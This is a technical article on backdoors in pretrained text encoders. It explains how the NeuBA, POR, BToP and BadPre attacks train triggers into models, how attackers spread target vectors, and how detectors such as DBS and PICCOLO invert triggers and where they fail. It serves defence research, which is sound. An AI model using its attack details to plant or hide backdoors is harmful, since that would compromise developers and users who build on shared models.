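# Finding backdoors in pretrained text encoders without labels: inverting triggers and target vectors

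## Backdoors planted in an encoder, and what a defender without labels can see

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In text, the trigger may be a rare token such as "cf", an ordinary word, a phrase or a whole sentence. Most early text backdoors tied the trigger to a label, so that any film review containing it, for example, was classified as positive. An attacker can also plant the backdoor one stage earlier, in a pretrained text encoder, a general-purpose component that people download and build classifiers on. An encoder has no labels, so the attacker picks a vector and trains the encoder to produce it whenever the trigger appears. The backdoor then carries over to whatever task the encoder is later used for, so the literature calls it task-agnostic.

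A defender checking such an encoder before using it also lacks labels. They can try trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for an input that activates the suspected backdoor, or target-vector inversion, which searches for the implanted output vector without identifying the trigger's tokens.

### Encoders and what people build on them

An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa turns text into vectors. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table maps each token to a vector called an embedding. A stack of transformer layers then mixes these vectors so that each output vector depends on the whole text. The encoder produces one vector per token, with 768 numbers in base-sized models and 1,024 in large ones.

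The task determines which of these vectors are used. BERT's tokenizer puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of every text, and sentence classifiers commonly take only the output at CLS. Named entity recognition, which marks each word as part of a name or not, needs the outputs of all the ordinary tokens. Prompt-based classifiers use the output at MASK, a token that stands for a blank, which the encoder learned to fill in during pretraining. For example, a developer wraps a review in a template like "It was a MASK movie", and the word that the model predicts for the blank determines the label.

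To turn the encoder into a classifier, a developer usually adds a head, often a single linear layer, and trains it on labelled examples. Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's weights. Prompt-tuning freezes the encoder and trains the head and a soft prompt, a handful of vectors inserted into the input (P-tuning) or into each attention layer (P-tuning v2). *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defence that searches for implanted vectors, puts the number of trained parameters at about 0.01% of fine-tuning's for P-tuning and 0.1% to 3% for P-tuning v2. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken or remove a backdoor, while prompt-tuning leaves the poisoned weights unchanged.

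### The backdoor as two conditions

Write f₀ for the clean encoder, f for the one the attacker releases, x for a clean sentence and x ⊕ t for the same sentence with trigger t inserted. The definition in Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, whose attack goes by the name NeuBA, comes down to two conditions:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) for clean sentences x

f(x ⊕ t) ≈ v_t for every sentence x

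Here v_t is the target vector, which depends on the trigger t but not on the sentence x. In the clean encoder f₀, adding one odd token barely changes the output, so f₀(x ⊕ t) ≈ f₀(x). If a developer puts a classification head g on the backdoored encoder f, the classifier computes g(f(x ⊕ t)) ≈ g(v_t) on triggered text, so every sentence containing t gets the same label. The attacker does not need to know the labels.

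The attacker needs no downstream data and no influence over how the developer trains, and can start from someone else's open model. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in under 70 on an RTX 3090 graphics card. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) uploaded a model to the public repository Hugging Face and openly described it as backdoored. Hugging Face confirmed that the threat was real.

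### Three ways to train it in

The two conditions become two terms in a training loss. In the notation of Wei and colleagues the attacker minimizes

λ_e · E[L_e(f(x ⊕ t), v_t)] + λ_u · E[L_u(f(x))]

over the encoder's weights. The effectiveness term L_e measures how far the output on triggered text still is from the target vector, the utility term L_u penalizes damage to behaviour on clean text, and the two λ's set the balance. The three attacks that recur in the detection literature fill in these terms differently.

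Shen and colleagues' attack, POR (predefined output representation), starts from two copies of a clean encoder. One copy stays frozen as a reference while the other is trained to contain the backdoor. On clean text, the loss is the mean squared error between the two copies' outputs, summed over every token. On triggered text, the loss pulls the CLS output towards the target vector and keeps the remaining tokens close to the reference. To attack named entity recognition, the attacker moves the outputs of all tokens instead of CLS alone. With nine triggers, the training set had 280,000 texts, made up of 100,000 clean texts and 20,000 texts for each trigger, with the trigger inserted five times in each.

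Zhang and colleagues train NeuBA without a reference copy, adding the backdoor loss to the encoder's ordinary pretraining loss and training on both together with a corpus of books. Wei and colleagues, who ran all three attacks, describe NeuBA's effectiveness term as mean squared error on CLS and its utility term as the usual fill-in-the-blank task.

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces the third attack, BToP. It targets prompt-based classifiers, so it changes the encoder's output at the MASK token. Its effectiveness term is the L2 distance between that output and the target vector, and it also uses the fill-in-the-blank loss to preserve clean behaviour. One pass over 30,000 sentences was enough to plant the backdoor.

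| Attack | Distance to target vector | What protects clean behaviour | Output it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | mean squared error | fill-in-the-blank loss | CLS |
| POR | mean squared error | match to a frozen clean copy, token by token | CLS, or all tokens for word-level tasks |
| BToP | L2 distance | fill-in-the-blank loss | MASK |

The choice of distance matters little to a defender, because both distances are smallest at the target vector (the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the output approaches the target, while that of the L2 distance does not). The utility term probably matters more. POR directly keeps the clean CLS output close to its original value, whereas NeuBA's fill-in-the-blank loss acts on the masked positions and does not constrain the CLS vector. That may be why NeuBA lowers accuracy more. When Wei and colleagues tested prompt-tuned RoBERTa-base on RTE, a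 textual inference benchmark, accuracy fell from 76.90% to 70.15% under NeuBA and to 75.45% under POR. They suspect that some clean sentences also trigger NeuBA's backdoor, and they could not get the attack to converge on three of the architectures they tried.

Planting a backdoor vector in an encoder does not guarantee a working attack on a given task after downstream training. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attack has its intended effect, but papers count it differently. Xu and colleagues report an average of 99.5% over six datasets for RoBERTa-large, but they count a success if any one of six triggers flips a correct prediction, and they fine-tuned on only 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. Zhang and colleagues report between 91.9% and 100% for BERT on three text tasks, taking the best result for each label over five random seeds.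 Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model its makers had published on Hugging Face, inserting each trigger at the beginning of the text. Its six triggers averaged 31.0%, with one at 98.7% and the rest below 30%, while POR's triggers averaged 78.3%. On frozen encoders, Wei and colleagues found rates above 99% in 39 of 72 experiments, but a few attacks failed, including NeuBA on BERT-large at 11.11%.

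Fine-tuning on enough data removes the backdoor. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, most triggers kept working until the fine-tuning set reached about 128,000 examples, and at 512,000 the attack failed. Most of the classification datasets they looked up on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples.

### Why attackers plant several vectors

The attacker knows v_t but not g, and the label g(v_t) is determined only when someone trains the head. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with different random seeds and found that the same trigger produced different labels. With a single vector the attacker gets only one label, and if that label is "spam" when the attacker wants spam to get through, the backdoor is useless. Using several vectors spread over the output space makes it more likely that one of them produces the label the attacker wants, and the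 attacker can find out which by querying the finished system.

For two classes, Shen and colleagues explain why an attacker would plant a vector v together with its negative. A linear head computes scores G(v) = Wv + B. The attacker wants a second vector with exactly reversed scores, −Wv − B, but has no control over W or B. Planting −v gives −Wv + B, which differs from the desired scores by 2B. So unless the bias B is large, the head assigns v and −v to different classes.

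The second construction, POR-2, extends this to more classes. It cuts the output vector into m equal blocks and fills each block with either all +1s or all −1s. This gives 2^m possible vectors, which are corners of a hypercube. With m = 4 and an output of 768 numbers, each block has 192 numbers, and the pattern (+, +, −, −) stands for 384 ones followed by 384 minus ones. This vector is orthogonal to (+, −, +, −) because the two agree in the first and last blocks and disagree in the middle two, so their inner product is 192 − 192 − 192 + 192 = 0. Its inner product with its exact opposite, (−, −, +, +), is −768.

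The inner product of two such vectors is 192 times the inner product of their four-entry sign patterns, so the vectors are orthogonal exactly when the patterns agree in two of the four blocks. There are sixteen possible patterns, but the vectors all lie in a four-dimensional space because four numbers determine each one. Mutually orthogonal non-zero vectors are linearly independent, so at most four of these vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The patterns (+, +, +, +), (+, +, −, −), (+, −, +, −) and (+, −, −, +) reach this limit, and any fifth vector is non-orthogonal to at least one of the four.

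Wei and colleagues built their test models with six triggers and six of these four-block vectors, which they describe as orthogonal, but six such vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another. Xu and colleagues, who list their own six patterns, say more exactly that each pair is either orthogonal or opposite. Their patterns, which have two pluses and two minuses each, form three opposite pairs, and taking one vector from each pair gives three that are mutually orthogonal. In Shen and colleagues' own version, with three blocks and eight vectors, no two are orthogonal, because three terms of ±1 cannot add up to zero. A defender who discarded recovered vectors for not being orthogonal would therefore discard real ones.

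An attacker wants target vectors that are spread out, and Shen and colleagues measured how much the spread helps triggers reach more labels. They compared POR-2, which uses hypercube corners, with POR-1, a sequence of nine vectors that goes from all −1 to all +1 by flipping one of eight blocks at a time. Consecutive POR-1 vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.75. Over ten repetitions, they counted the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger reached. On AG News, which sorts news into four topics, POR-1 reached 75% of the labels and POR-2 reached 95%. On a YouTube dataset with nine classes, the figures were 45.6% and 67.8%, rising to 58% and 82% when they roughly doubled the number of triggers. Six or eight vectors are therefore enough for a task with a few classes, but they miss some labels in a task with many.

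### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the encoder's weights and can run it on any input, compute gradients and read every output. They also have some clean sentences, which are easy to get. Wei and colleagues use 2,000 from WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The defender has no class labels and does not know the trigger, the target vector or how many triggers there are, if any.

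Several obvious checks fail for a defender without labels. Accuracy on clean text reveals little. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, BERT scored 93.6% on a sentiment benchmark without the backdoor and 93.2% with it. Inspecting the embedding table does not help with POR either, because the backdoor is in the transformer layers. Shen and colleagues showed this by swapping parts between a clean and a backdoored BERT and comparing outputs on triggered text. A clean embedding table under backdoored layers reproduced the backdoored output (cosine similarity 1.00), while a backdoored table under clean layers did not (−0.02).

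A list of suspicious rare words is not much better. Zhang and colleagues recommend rare triggers because they found that words that appear in the fine-tuning data lose much of their effect, with attack success under 20% on an email spam dataset. But in Shen and colleagues' tests, the trigger "the" occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning set and still needed only 1.72 insertions on average to flip a prediction. The triggers that fine-tuning did weaken were related to the task, such as "bad" in a sentiment classifier, which needed 14.8 insertions. The two papers use different measures and different attacks, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, but a defender cannot assume that the trigger is rare. Nor can a defender assume that it is short, since Shen and colleagues also planted "Don Quixote" and single words of up to nine tokens.

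A defender could also leave the backdoor in place and filter inputs at run time. Xu and colleagues tried deleting every word whose removal made the sentence more probable under GPT-2. On the two datasets they tested, the filter lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points, and BToP still succeeded 87.9% and 79.7% of the time.

The backdoor is defined by two conditions: f(x) stays near its natural place, and f(x ⊕ t) lies near v_t. Together they imply two things that a defender can check without labels. First, inserting the trigger moves the output a long way. Second, it brings the outputs for different sentences together. Even if f(x) and f(y) are far apart, f(x ⊕ t) and f(y ⊕ t) both lie near v_t. *Patronus* (2025) shows this by projecting the outputs of a BERT model with POR backdoors down to two dimensions, using 1,000 random samples. The triggered texts form a dense cluster well away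 from the clean ones. Making this plot requires knowing the triggers, and the defender has to find the cluster without them.

Scanning a finished classifier is easier, because the defender can take each label in turn and search for a small insertion that sends every sentence to that label. A bare encoder has no labels to search over. The defender can either train a small surrogate head to provide labels or define the search objective on the encoder's outputs alone, using the displacement and convergence just described.

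Both signs presuppose a target vector, but BadPre, an attack on pretrained encoders by Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), has none. Each clean training pair consists of a sentence with a blank and the word that belongs there. The attacker copies clean pairs, inserts a trigger such as "cf" at a random position in each copied sentence, and replaces the correct word with a random one. Replacing it with its antonym worked less well. The encoder then trains on the clean and poisoned pairs together and learns to produce wrong representations for triggered sentences, but the training doesn't specify which wrong representations. This untargeted attack makes downstream models fail (by up to 100% on some of the ten tasks tested) without steering them to a chosen answer. Because nothing in the training pushes triggered sentences toward a common representation, a search for such convergence may find nothing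 even in a thoroughly backdoored encoder. Displacement could still show up, though the loss does not require that either.

### Task-agnostic backdoors and "task-agnostic" detectors

"Task-agnostic" has a second meaning in this literature, which makes it easy to pick the wrong tool. TABDet, which Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, is task-agnostic in the sense that one detector handles classifiers built for different tasks. It looks for ordinary backdoors, which turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The ambiguity persists in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents TABDet as "the first task-agnostic backdoor detector".

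TABDet tests a fixed list of candidate triggers instead of searching for one. Lyu and colleagues took 62,599 phrases from the Google Books corpus and inserted each into eight clean samples at two positions. They ran these texts through the suspect model and recorded the scores it gave to the correct and incorrect answers. The list need not contain the real trigger, because fragments of a trigger often partly activate the backdoor. In one backdoored sentence classifier, two words from a longer trigger cut accuracy from 0.97 to 0.2. The method covers sentence classification, question answering and named entity recognition, which produce different numbers of scores, so the researchers compress each model's scores into a fixed-size summary that keeps the extreme values. A small neural network then learns from these summaries to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

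On 210 test models, 101 of them backdoored, TABDet reached an AUC of 0.94. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUC was highest on sentence classification, at 0.98, and lowest on named entity recognition, at 0.86. With a shorter list of 24,267 two-word phrases, the overall AUC dropped to 0.81. Lyu and colleagues say TABDet does not handle triggers that are a writing style instead of inserted words.

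These are good results for the problem TABDet addresses, but the method needs a model with a task head, clean samples with their correct labels, and a training set of models labeled as clean or backdoored (210 models here, 102 of them backdoored). An encoder's defender lacks all three. Without a task head, a freshly downloaded encoder has no output scores for TABDet to record.

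## Searching for trigger tokens by gradient: the relaxations in DBS and PICCOLO

DBS and PICCOLO, both published in 2022 by overlapping teams at Purdue and Rutgers, scan trained text classifiers for backdoors. For each label, they use gradient descent to search for words that make the classifier assign that label to a handful of clean sentences. Because they need labels, neither applies directly to an encoder without a classifier. But much of each method addresses a problem that any gradient-based search for trigger tokens faces, with or without labels. Gradient descent works by making small changes to continuous values, and tokens are discrete, so it can't move gradually from one token to another.

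### Why gradients stop at the embedding table

With f for the encoder and g for the classification head, the search for a trigger t that leads to label y is

minimize over t: E[CE(g(f(x ⊕ t)), y)]

where the average runs over the clean sentences x, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. A value near zero means that the classifier is almost certain of y on every sentence.

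Here t is a list of token numbers. BERT has 30,522 tokens, and the embedding of token 2126 ("way") is row 2126 of a table. There is no row 2126.3, so the loss has no derivative with respect to the token number. Everything after the table is differentiable, so the gradient reaches the embedding vectors but goes no further. Trying all combinations is also impractical, since there are about 930 million possible triggers of just two tokens.

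One way to avoid the embedding table is to optimize the trigger's embedding vector directly. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, shows how this fails on a sentiment classifier with the trigger "immensity". Optimization found a vector that flipped all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. The table contains some 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, and the model was trained only on those points. Its behaviour everywhere else is more or less arbitrary, so an unconstrained optimizer will find vectors that make it output y. This happens in clean models as well, so a low loss at such a vector is no evidence of a backdoor.

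### Mixtures of tokens

Both methods replace the choice of a token by a weighted average of all tokens. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, the paper that introduces DBS (its first author is not the Shen of the POR attack), define the set of allowed vectors as the convex hull of the vocabulary:

V = { Σ_j α_j e(c_j) : α_j ≥ 0, Σ_j α_j = 1 }

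Here e(c_j) is the embedding of the j-th token and α_j is its weight. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0 (a "one-hot" vector), the average is exactly the embedding of a real token. The weights vary continuously, so the gradient can pass through the embeddings and adjust them. To keep the weights positive with a sum of 1, DBS computes them from unconstrained scores w_j with a softmax:

α_j = exp(w_j / T) / Σ_k exp(w_k / T)

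The number T is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The scores are the same in every row. If the embeddings of A, B and C were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the mixture at temperature 1 would be about (0.58, 0.15), which doesn't match any of the three embeddings. At temperature 0.25 it would be about (0.98, 0.02), which is close to the embedding of A.

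Restricting the search to the hull does not alone solve the "lankan" problem. Most of the hull consists of blends that the model never saw in training, and at the default temperature of 1 the optimizer can settle on a blend that gives small weights to a great many tokens. When Shen, Liu and colleagues ran the search at this temperature, the loss became extremely small for both backdoored and clean models.

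Starting at a low temperature would force near-one-hot results, but the search then gets stuck, partly because of the derivative of the softmax. A token's weight α_j changes with its own score at the rate α_j(1 − α_j)/T. For token C, this rate is 0.082 at temperature 1 and 0.0013 at temperature 0.25, about sixty times less. If C were the real trigger, the optimizer would get almost no signal to raise its score once A had taken the lead. Shen, Liu and colleagues plotted the loss of a real backdoored model at low temperature and found many steep peaks, most of them at valid tokens that don't activate the backdoor.

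### How DBS moves the temperature

DBS starts the search at a high temperature and lowers it only while the loss is small. The attacker trained the model to give the target label whenever the real trigger appears, so the trigger's one-hot weights give a small loss at every temperature. At a high temperature, a wide region around those weights also has a small loss. This region shrinks as the temperature falls, but it always contains the trigger. If the optimizer stays inside the region as it shrinks, it should reach the trigger.

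For one candidate label y the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take clean sentences (20 per class) and insert ten trigger positions, each with its own score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower the average cross-entropy to y.
3. After a fixed number of epochs, compare the loss with a bound. If the loss is below the bound, divide the temperature by 2.
4. If the loss is above the bound, multiply the temperature by 5, but never let it exceed 2, and add random normal noise to all the scores.
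5. If all ten positions have become one-hot while the loss is below the bound, store these tokens as the best trigger so far.
6. Stop after 200 epochs.

Starting from temperature 1, three successful checks bring it to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A failed check then raises it to 0.625, and a second failure in a row would give 3.125, which the cap reduces to 2. One failure therefore undoes a little more than two successes. The noise matters as much as the heat, because without it the optimizer could slide back to the same wrong token. (The paper's prose has the algorithm try noise first and raise the temperature only if that fails, while its pseudocode does both at once.)

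Backtracking only makes sense because the search can detect a bad local minimum from its loss. A working trigger must have a loss close to zero, so anything with a clearly higher loss is a wrong answer. In most optimization problems nobody knows how low the loss can go, so a local minimum looks like a good result.

The defender runs the search for every label and keeps the result with the lowest loss, assuming that in a backdoored model the loss for the attacker's target label is far below the loss for any other label. The defender then flags the model as backdoored if this lowest loss falls below a threshold, assuming that it is far smaller in a backdoored model than in a clean one. Shen, Liu and colleagues fitted the threshold for each task on a quarter of the training models, knowing which of them were backdoored.

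The second assumption holds less well for sentiment classifiers, because ordinary words such as "wonderful" can push a review towards "positive" even in a clean model. The researchers therefore added an auxiliary clean classifier to the optimization for these models, to make sure the search found neutral words. So DBS, as tested, needed labels, other models with known status and, for sentiment, a clean model of the same kind.

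### DBS against four other searches

TrojAI, a programme of the US research agency IARPA, supplied the test models. Each of its competition rounds contains hundreds of language models, and about half of them are backdoored. The triggers are characters, words or phrases. Some work anywhere in the input, and others work only in one part of it. Round 6 has sentiment classifiers, round 7 has models for named entity recognition, and round 8 has models for question answering.

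Shen, Liu and colleagues compared DBS with four methods, three of which come from work on adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to fool a clean model. UAT keeps real tokens at every step. It uses the gradient at the current embedding to estimate how much replacing the token would change the loss, then swaps in the token with the best estimate. Like DBS, ASCC uses a convex hull, originally over about ten synonyms for each word. The researchers widened the hull to the whole vocabulary and kept ASCC's penalty that pushes the weights towards one-hot values. The genetic algorithm uses no gradients and instead mutates and selects from a population of 300 candidates over ten generations. T-Miner, which was built to find backdoors, trains a text generator to change the classifier's answer while editing random word sequences as little as possible, then tests the words the generator inserts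 most often. It needs no clean sentences.

| Test set | DBS | ASCC | UAT | T-Miner | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 6, sentiment | 0.954 | 0.766 | 0.854 | 0.520 | 0.798 |
| Round 7, named entities | 0.916 | 0.686 | 0.897 | not run | 0.638 |
| Round 8, question answering | 0.905 | 0.695 | 0.783 | not run | 0.667 |

The figures are the share of models each method classified correctly. Guessing gives about 0.5, and T-Miner did barely better. T-Miner and the genetic algorithm were slow, and the researchers ran them only on subsets of the models. On named entities, UAT came within two points of DBS, while ASCC and the genetic algorithm trailed DBS by more than 20.

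On one backdoored question-answering model, the researchers tracked each method's loss over time. ASCC quickly reached a low loss in a region without the trigger, but the loss jumped when its penalty forced the weights to become one-hot. UAT's loss fluctuated because it predicts the effect of swapping a whole token using an estimate that is accurate only for small changes. DBS also entered the wrong region at first, but it backtracked and found the real trigger.

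In an ablation on 40 models per task, removing cooling reduced accuracy more than removing backtracking. Without cooling, accuracy dropped from 0.925–0.975 to 0.600–0.625. Precision was below 0.6 because the search found blends with a low loss in clean models, which raised false alarms. Without backtracking, accuracy was 0.85–0.90, and recall fell to 0.70–0.80 because the search got stuck and missed real triggers.

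*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats two figures from the DBS paper: 1,584 TrojAI models, and a fall in attack success from 0.987 to 0.058 after the researchers used the recovered triggers to train the backdoors away. However, the DBS paper's counts per round add up to 1,548 models, and its results table gives an average attack success of 0.978 before removal. These small differences don't change the conclusion that the recovered tokens were close enough to the real triggers to be useful for repair.

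### PICCOLO searches over words

PICCOLO addresses a different weakness. A trigger word often consists of several tokens, and a search that treats them as independent can mix tokens from different words. For example, BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues ran GBDA on a model with this trigger. GBDA is an attack that also relaxes tokens, using a softmax with random noise on the scores. With three trigger positions, it put large weights on "im", "van" and "duty" in all three. These tokens flipped the prediction for 70% of the sentences, against 100% for the real trigger, and no combination of the ten highest-ranked tokens from each position flipped more than 70%.

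PICCOLO therefore puts the weights on words. It replaces the tokenizer and the embedding lookup by two matrix multiplications,

e = x · M_w2t · M_t2e

where x is a vector of weights over a dictionary of about 7,000 common words. The matrix M_w2t lists the tokens of each word in seven slots, with padding in front for shorter words, and M_t2e is the model's embedding table. If x is one-hot, the product is the same set of embeddings that the original model would look up, apart from the padding, which Liu and colleagues assume has no effect. If x gives "immensity" a weight of 0.4, then "im", "men" and "sity" each get 0.4 in their own slots. The three pieces rise and fall together, and the search cannot assemble "im-van-duty".

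To get the weights, PICCOLO does not use a softmax. Each weight is

x_i = (tanh(z_i) + 1) / 2

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the other weights are. Every 30 epochs the algorithm rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A softmax imposes that sum at every step, so one word can gain only what the others lose. Liu and colleagues found this too restrictive. In one model with a six-word trigger, the trigger word "immune" stood out from the other words only when they delayed the normalization.

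PICCOLO's loss has four terms. The first is cross-entropy to the candidate label, as in DBS. The second favours words that produce large values in the coordinates of the CLS output that matter most to the classifier. The third pushes the weights down while too many of them are above 0.5. The fourth is optional and requires a clean model trained for the same task. It discourages words that have the same effect on that model.

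PICCOLO optimizes two word vectors for 100 epochs and keeps the ten highest-ranked words from each (twenty for GPT models). It then inserts these words into the clean sentences, alone and in pairs. If any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences to the candidate label, PICCOLO classifies the model as backdoored.

### Word discriminativity analysis

Long triggers often fail that test. One TrojAI model has a trigger of seven random words, among them "discern", "commentator" and "belief". No single word or pair from it has a high attack success rate. The combination "discern belief commentator" does, but PICCOLO ranked "commentator" only 330th, and testing all triples from the top 330 words would take a lot of computation. Building the phrase greedily doesn't work either, because "discern" alone is not the word with the highest success rate.

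PICCOLO checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to one of the words PICCOLO has found, rather than reconstructing the trigger phrase. The idea is that a model trained on poisoned data learns to detect trigger words and uses them in its decision, even if a single word is not enough to change the answer.

To check a word w, the defender inserts it at random positions into half of a set of sentences and trains a linear classifier to tell from the CLS output whether w is present. The classifier's weights θ describe how the encoder represents the presence of w. In a trial with a pretrained BERT, using 500 random words and 4,000 sentences per word, the classifiers averaged more than 90% accuracy.

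The second part measures how much each coordinate of the CLS output affects the output of the head g. The defender draws random CLS vectors from a normal distribution, varies one coordinate at a time through five values across its natural range, and records how much the candidate label's score changes relative to the score of the label the head originally gave. The average change is the importance I_i of coordinate i. The final score is the dot product θ · I, and PICCOLO flags the model if it exceeds 170. For the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while a clean model's top-ranked word, "ignite", scored at most 119.

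Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoored classifier and a detector for one of its trigger words solve nearly the same task, so their weights should point in similar directions. This reasoning is looser than the formula suggests, because I_i is the width of a range and can't be negative. It measures how much a coordinate matters, but not whether a higher value makes the label more or less likely. The threshold is empirical, set above the values clean models produce. Still, removing the check lowered accuracy on the round 6 test set from 0.907 to 0.769, because PICCOLO then missed many backdoors. Separately, replacing words with tokens lowered accuracy to 0.819, and going back to a softmax lowered it to 0.776.

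### How well PICCOLO did on classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested 3,839 models, of which 1,932 had backdoors. Most (3,256) came from TrojAI rounds 5 to 7. The others were recurrent networks from the T-Miner work and models with two attacks that have no fixed trigger phrase. The defender had at most 20 clean sentences per label.

On the round 6 test set, PICCOLO correctly classified 91.7% of the DistilBERT models and 89.6% of the GPT models. GBDA reached 64.6% and 75.0%, and T-Miner was close to guessing, at 53% and 51% on a sample of 100 models of each type. On the round 7 test set, PICCOLO's accuracy was between 85.4% and 92.7%, depending on the architecture. DBS was more accurate than PICCOLO on round 6 (95.4% against about 90.7%), but its threshold was fitted to labelled models from the same round.

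PICCOLO also entered the official TrojAI competition, where the organizers score submissions on hidden models. It ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. In round 5, other teams did better by training classifiers on the models TrojAI had released, which worked because many triggers occurred in both the released and the hidden sets. PICCOLO added a trained classifier for that round.

Detection became harder as triggers became longer. The table gives the share of backdoored models that PICCOLO caught.

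| TrojAI round | Character triggers | Word triggers | Phrase triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Round 5 has the lowest figures because its phrases include meaningful sentences, some longer than 30 words. PICCOLO missed most of the 19 models whose trigger was the same 31-word sentence. It also caught only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models when the trigger words were outside its 7,000-word dictionary, though a larger dictionary that contained the words brought this back to 83% or more. A list of common words may leave out rare strings such as "cf", which attackers of encoders favor.

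PICCOLO's top ten words included at least one real trigger word for 10 of 12 backdoored DistilBERT models from round 6, while GBDA's did for one of the 12. PICCOLO usually finds part of the trigger, and its method for deciding whether a model is backdoored is designed to work with only part.

### Triggers without fixed words

Both papers also report good results on attacks whose trigger is a pattern. Hidden Killer rewrites sentences into an unusual syntactic form, such as one that begins with a "when you" clause, and Combination Lock replaces words with chosen synonyms. DBS reached an accuracy of 0.95 on Hidden Killer and 1.00 on Combination Lock, and PICCOLO reached at least 0.9 on both. Liu and colleagues attribute the success to differences in word counts. For one task, "when you" occurs 3 times in the clean training data and 120 times in the poisoned data, so the classifier learns to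 associate these words with the target label, and a search over words can find them.

The DBS figures come from 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack, and the threshold seems to have been chosen using those same models. It was 0.3 for the two attacks above and 1 for SOS, whose backdoor works only if all the trigger words are present. DBS reached 0.875 on SOS. A cross-entropy of 0.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.74 for the target label, and a cross-entropy of 1 to 0.37, which is below even odds on a two-class task. A defender who doesn't know the attack would not know which threshold to use.

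Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, dispute the Hidden Killer results. They found that PICCOLO and DBS recover effective words only for certain choices of clean sentences, and that making the right choice requires knowing the trigger. They calculate that a random choice gives words with a success rate of 0.8 less than 5% of the time. Triggers based on writing style, or on the statistical traces of machine-generated text, are also a problem because the triggered sentences need not share any words. Instead of searching the input, their method slightly changes the model's attention weights until a few sentences get a chosen label, then checks whether other sentences get it too. Its AUC averages above 0.95 on three such attacks.

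Xie, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* that a search that only minimizes the classification loss does not favor natural text, although an attacker may choose a trigger that reads naturally. In one round 6 model, the nonsense word "marven" had a lower loss than the real trigger, "tale". Their method, SemInv, adds a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability, which shifts the search towards "tale". They also test whether a recovered trigger behaves very differently when its position, its length or the source label changes, since real triggers often work only under certain conditions.

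SemInv beat the better of DBS and PICCOLO by 1 to 3% on rounds 6 to 8, a modest gain that is smaller than the differences between laboratories running the same method. On the round 6 test set, SemInv's accuracy was 0.942, a lead of 1.84% over its nearest competitor, so DBS scored about 0.925 or lower. The original DBS paper had reported 0.954 on round 6. UAT shows a similar drop, from 0.854 to 0.802. Xie and colleagues also compared the recovered words with the real triggers. DBS did poorly, often finding tokens near the trigger instead of the trigger itself, and PICCOLO did better because it works with whole words. All the methods, including SemInv, recovered only a limited part of the trigger.

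### Results outside the benchmark

The TrojAI models were made with a common recipe. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* how much the detectors' accuracy depends on it. On 140 sentiment classifiers from round 9, PICCOLO correctly identified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones. DBS identified 83% and 69%, well below its results on round 6.

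Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored RoBERTa-base models on two datasets, with a rare word, a natural sentence or a syntactic pattern as the trigger. Word triggers were the easiest to find. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, PICCOLO caught almost none of the models even though the attacker's settings were ordinary. Liu and colleagues had reported that it caught 18 of 20 BERT models backdoored with Hidden Killer on SST-2. The two setups differ in architecture and in many training details, but a scanner whose detection rate can fall from 90% to near zero between them is hard to rely on. Yan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make both DBS and PICCOLO much less reliable through the choice of training settings alone.

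Searching by label has a more basic weakness, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CSO-LLM* for large language models used as classifiers. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a small Flan-T5 model that rates film reviews, and the backdoor worked on every test review. They then scored each of the roughly 30,000 tokens by how strongly it moved negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first, followed by other words of praise or competence, while "seriously" ranked 830th. Words that naturally belong to a class outrank the trigger, and they score similarly in a clean model, so the scores alone don't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

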